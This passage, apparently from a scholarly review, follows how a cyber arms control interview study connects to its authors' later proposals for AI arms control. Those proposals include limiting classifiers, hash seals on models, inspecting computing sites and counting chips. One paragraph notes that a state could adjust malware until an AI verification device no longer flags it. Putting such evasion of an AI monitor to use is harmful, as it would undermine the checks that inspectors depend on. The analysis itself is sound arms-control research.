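Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach?* presented the study to technology professionals. The magazine added its own emphasis by calling the lack of political will perhaps the "most chilling" challenge, and the article's author feared that governments might not talk until an attack had killed hundreds of thousands of people.

The Stimson Center refers readers to Reinhold's study for the arguments against cyber arms control. It also cites the study for the proposal to regulate "behaviors and outcomes", which it makes its own first recommendation. But it does not think the proposal removes the problem of definition, because rules about behaviour would still need to specify whether they cover sabotage, espionage, information operations or tools that mainly threaten human rights.

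Reinhold and colleagues call for states to negotiate binding rules. The Stimson Center considers a binding instrument unlikely at present, and the UN's record in 2025 and 2026 supports that expectation. The Center prefers a mix of formal and informal arrangements, including "mini regimes" for particular threats, over one umbrella agreement.

Its account of the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates the international trade in conventional weapons, also shows a possible way around a veto. When negotiators failed to reach consensus in March 2013, supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Russia never joined, and the United States signed but did not ratify. A cyber treaty adopted this way might also leave out some of the states whose behaviour it most needs to regulate.

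## How the study relates to the authors' work on AI arms control

Reinhold and Reuter also write about military AI, but there is little sign that the interviews shaped that work, even though AI is also software. Reinhold's most detailed proposal for AI arms control appeared before the interview article, and his later writing on AI goes in a different direction.

### What the dates allow

The interviews took place in December 2021 and January 2022. In October 2022, Reinhold and Schörnig published the edited volume *Armament, Arms Control and Artificial Intelligence* (Reinhold and Schörnig 2022), which contains Reinhold's chapter "Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence". The interview article followed in 2023, so the chapter could not draw on it, although Reinhold may have had the experts' answers in mind while finishing the chapter.

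*Cyber Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a companion chapter in the same volume, suggests that some of the ideas predate the interviews. Reinhold and Reuter cite no work in it newer than 2020, although they last accessed one web source on 3 January 2022, in the middle of the interview period. They already describe dual use, the effortless copying of code, the difficulty of attribution and the lack of anything to count, but they don't mention the interviews. If one project influenced the other, the technical writing may have influenced the interviews.

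Reinhold and Reuter also came to the subject in other ways. In October 2020, Herpig (2020) listed Reinhold among the experts in the acknowledgements of *Securing Artificial Intelligence*, a report on the security of the machine-learning supply chain. Two months later, Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2020) published *The CCW Debate and Its Implications for VSD*, on the international debate about lethal autonomous weapons.

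Reinhold's dissertation includes both lines of work but keeps them separate. The interview study is in a part on concepts and challenges, and the companion chapter on cyber weapons and AI is in a part on threats and technological trends. "Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence" is not among the 12 publications that make up the dissertation.

The documented links between the interviews and the AI chapter are a shared author and a shared set of problems. The ten long interviews could also have changed the researcher's thinking without being cited, but any connection beyond the documented ones is inference.

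### Dividing a weapon into parts

In "Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence", Reinhold draws on the debate about cyberspace, where states have not agreed on what counts as a weapon. He divides a military AI system into four parts that states could limit separately: the training data, the classifiers, the model and the effector, which is the weapon itself.

In his introduction to *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* by Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues (2025), Reinhold describes how developers build such a system. They collect a large amount of data and balance it to avoid biases. A learning algorithm finds patterns in the data and stores them in a model. The developers then test the model on some of the original data and fine-tune it by hand. A classifier uses such patterns to sort what a sensor picks up into categories, such as "person" or "vehicle".

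One of Reinhold's examples is a rule that would let a classifier detect people but not judge whether they are combatants. Under this rule, the camera software on an armed drone could mark a figure in a field as a person, which might help the operator avoid hitting civilians. It could not label the figure a soldier, so a human would have to make that judgement. An inspector could look at the categories the classifier can return and run test images through it, which is a more definite task than working out what somebody intends to do with an exploit.

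The rule has gaps, however. A manufacturer could replace the category "combatant" with "person carrying a rifle", which would pick out mostly the same people. A drone that fires at every person it detects would also comply, because it doesn't classify anyone as a combatant, yet it would be more dangerous than the drone the rule forbids. Negotiators would therefore also have to limit the effector, for instance by requiring a human decision before it fires.

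Developers need labelled pictures of combatants to teach software to recognise them, so a limit on training data could reinforce the limit on the classifier. Reinhold and Reuter raise the possibility of regulating trade in training data and leave the details to Reinhold's AI chapter. But they point out that people can copy data as easily as finished programs. A state that already has the pictures can train the forbidden classifier at any time.

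### Checking the model and the site

Reinhold's AI chapter also covers verification and confidence-building. Inspectors who have examined a model need some assurance that nobody replaces it after they leave. In the companion chapter, Reinhold and Reuter describe a digital seal that could help. The seal is a hash of the trained software, like the hashes in ExTRUST, so any later change to the software produces a different hash. If the inspectors recompute the hash on the drone and it matches, the model is the one they approved.

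The seal works only if the model stays fixed. Some systems keep learning from feedback while in use, which would change the hash even if nobody had cheated. In the legal part of the 2025 compendium, Hoffberger-Pippan considers it arguable that states should prohibit this kind of learning, at least in weapons that find and attack targets without further human input. The concern is unpredictable behaviour, but the ban would also make a seal workable. The seal would still not reveal a second, unapproved model on another computer.

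Reinhold's other approach uses features of a computing site that inspectors can measure without examining code, such as power, cooling, network capacity and staff. He takes this list from his work on cyberspace. He and Reuter had published a chapter on verification in cyberspace in March 2019, well before the interviews. A site that trains large models needs a lot of electricity and cooling. If a state had declared a small research facility and inspectors found cooling equipment for thousands of processors, they would have good reason to ask questions, though they would not yet know whether the site served the army or a hospital.

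Confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information, reduce mistrust without necessarily limiting any weapon. States could declare their largest computing sites before accepting any cap on them. Reinhold and colleagues' coding table includes similar advice from one of the ten experts, who was asked about adapting the Chemical Weapons Convention's methods to cyberspace and said that states would need "a lot of transparency, a lot of information". This advice is common in arms control, so Reinhold may not have taken it from the interviews.

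Reinhold and Reuter also suggest using AI as an inspection tool. A trained algorithm could estimate how closely a new file resembles a known cyberweapon, even if someone has rewritten a few lines so that it no longer matches a list of forbidden code.

Their more ambitious idea is a device that examines a state's software and reports only whether it is a weapon. The state would reveal little else, much as a cover over re-entry vehicles lets inspectors count warheads without seeing them. But before anyone could train the device on examples, states would have to agree which examples are weapons. That may be easier than agreeing on a written definition, though the underlying dispute is the same. Reinhold and Reuter warn elsewhere in the chapter that an attacker who obtains an AI system's model and training data can rebuild the system and calculate how it will respond. A state could use such a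 copy to adjust its malware until the device no longer classified it as a weapon.

### Can hard limits and rules about behaviour be reconciled?

In the AI chapter, Reinhold argues for hard limits that inspectors can verify. In the interview article, he and his coauthors recommend regulating behaviour because they doubt that states can define or verify the technology. This tension already existed within the 2022 volume, where Reinhold and Reuter call AI algorithms "immune to any kind of countability" and see no way to tell civilian from military AI beyond the purpose its owner declares.

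Separating code from the equipment needed to produce it resolves much of the conflict. Training a large AI model takes far more hardware than the laptop that can hold an exploit. Reinhold (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, semiconductors, and the new geopolitics of security*, cites an estimate that OpenAI used 200,000 chips to train GPT-5. Inspectors can find a site of that size. States could therefore cap large-scale training while regulating cyber operations by their effects.

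This does not help with a small classifier for a drone, which developers may be able to train on ordinary equipment. Once any model is finished, its owner can copy it like an exploit. Hard limits are therefore best suited to the training of the largest systems, which are not necessarily the ones armies put into weapons.

The limit on classifiers falls somewhere between the two approaches, because it concerns what a tool can do but does not ban AI as such. Malware's effect depends on the computer it reaches, but developers build a classifier's categories into it, so an inspector could find a violation before anyone used the drone. A treaty that only prohibits certain acts would not make this possible.

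Inspections would still require access to military software, and the interviewees expected states to refuse it. But one of them recalled that negotiators had once developed "managed access" to make inspections of suspected sites possible. Managed access lets the host protect secrets while inspectors check a particular point. The remark, which Reinhold and colleagues quote in their coding table, suggests that negotiators can invent verification methods when governments want a treaty.

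Governments may also be unwilling to accept arms control for AI. A cap on computing sites would affect companies that train models for civilian customers, and a state that hopes to lead in AI has an obvious reason to reject it. Hard limits on AI may be easier to verify than limits on exploits, but states that accept them could have to give up more.

### From limits to assessment

Reinhold's contribution to the 2025 compendium introduces AI and its military uses. The compendium's texts began as briefs for four seminars held for the European Union and its member states. Reinhold explains that armed forces want AI mainly for two purposes. One is to process large amounts of data so that people can decide faster. A US project called Convergence, for example, aims to cut the time between detecting a target and firing at it from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. The other is to let uncrewed systems operate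 over longer distances or without a radio connection.

Reinhold keeps the 2022 chapter's explanation of how data becomes a model, but leaves out the limits on each part and the inspection of computing sites. He adds that demand for AI is closely tied to geopolitical tensions over microprocessors. None of the 45 notes to the section on military AI, which he wrote with two coauthors, cites the interview article. This is weak evidence that the study did not influence the section, because a short primer on AI has little need to cite a study of cyber arms control.

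In November 2025, the CNTR Monitor, an arms control report from the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF), focused on AI. CNTR is the institute's research cluster for arms control in the natural and technical sciences. Reinhold and Reuter are among the report's 16 authors (PRIF, 2025). According to PEASEC, Reuter's research group in Darmstadt, the report covers AI in military planning, the risk that AI could simplify the production of chemical and biological weapons, and the use of AI to verify agreements. The work on verification continues an idea from the 2022 companion chapter, that AI could evaluate the large amounts of data that monitoring produces.

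Reuter and Stefka Schmid contributed a chapter on what they call a geopolitical innovation race, a term they had developed with two colleagues in an article based on government documents. According to the article's abstract, which PEASEC reproduces, governments pursue AI for economic advantage and status as well as security, and are open to cooperation as well as rivalry. This adds to the interview study's account of political will, because if a state wants AI partly for its economy, a treaty that made it feel safer would remove only some of its reasons to compete.

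In the 2026 article, Reinhold addresses researchers in technology assessment, a field that informs policymakers about the likely consequences of new technologies. He argues that their methods are too slow for AI because armies in Ukraine adapt commercial products within weeks and test them in combat. He recommends semiconductors as a prime subject for study because they have "measurable and quantifiable parameters" and competition between companies makes technical progress fairly visible.

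Reinhold still favors things that can be measured, as in the 2022 chapter, but now applies this preference to the chips instead of the building that houses them. The chip industry also has bottlenecks that malicious code lacks. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and much of the manufacturing takes place in Taiwan. A government that wants to know who can build large AI systems can therefore start with a few suppliers.

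Reinhold does not propose a treaty on this basis. He describes US restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China, but these are not arms control in the sense of agreed limits, because one state imposes them on a rival. Counting chips would also be a rough measure of military strength. When the Chinese company DeepSeek announced its R1 model in early 2025, it said the model could compete with Western ones at much lower hardware costs. The chipmaker Nvidia lost about 17 per cent of its market value in a day, which Reinhold uses to show how nervous investors are. The episode also illustrates a problem for any cap on chips, because better software lets developers do more with the same number.

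The 2026 article does not list the interview article among its references. Reinhold instead points to an analysis of national security doctrines that he published with Schörnig and others in 2024, and to his own tracking of technical capabilities. He also says that his recommendations do not come from an empirical study, so it is hard to present them as a result of the interviews. He does want assessments to examine source code and hardware and to involve computer scientists, much as he and his coauthors had asked for more technical expertise in research on cyber arms control. But he had argued for a technical approach throughout his dissertation, so this theme may not come from the interviews.

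### The questions about autonomous weapons

The interview guide's unexplained questions about autonomous military systems are a more concrete connection to AI. The interviewer says that the research team examines "the websites of arms-producing corporations for narratives" on human control. The interviewer then describes how companies present teams of humans and machines as indispensable on a contested battlefield, and asks the expert to comment on the slogan "The Future of Autonomy Isn't Human-Less. It's Human More".

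The study closely matches a later paper from the same research group. PEASEC lists *Envisioning Human-Machine Interaction in Future Warfare* (2025), by Thea Riebe, Anja-Liisa Gonsior, Lilian Reichert and Christian Reuter, as published in *Global Society*. According to its subtitle, the paper studies defence industry narratives on human control of autonomous weapon systems.

The people involved also overlap, and Reuter is an author of both works. In the dissertation's acknowledgements, Reinhold thanks Gonsior for support as a student assistant and Reichert as a coauthor, though of a paper on submarine cables. Gonsior also wrote a master's thesis on bias in lethal autonomous weapons, according to PEASEC's staff page.

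The questions therefore probably came from the project that led to the 2025 paper. This is an inference from the subject and the people involved, and it does not establish that Riebe and her coauthors used any answers from the ten cyber experts. Two projects in one group could have used the same document as a template, and someone may have left the first set of questions in by mistake. Even if the group asked the same people about both subjects in one round of interviews, that would not mean that the findings on cyberweapons had influenced the work on autonomous weapons.

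The interview study's closest successor in subject is about cyberspace. It is a 2026 paper by Anja-Liisa Krichbaum, Pleil and Reuter, listed by PEASEC, on lessons from elsewhere for regulating cyber weapons.
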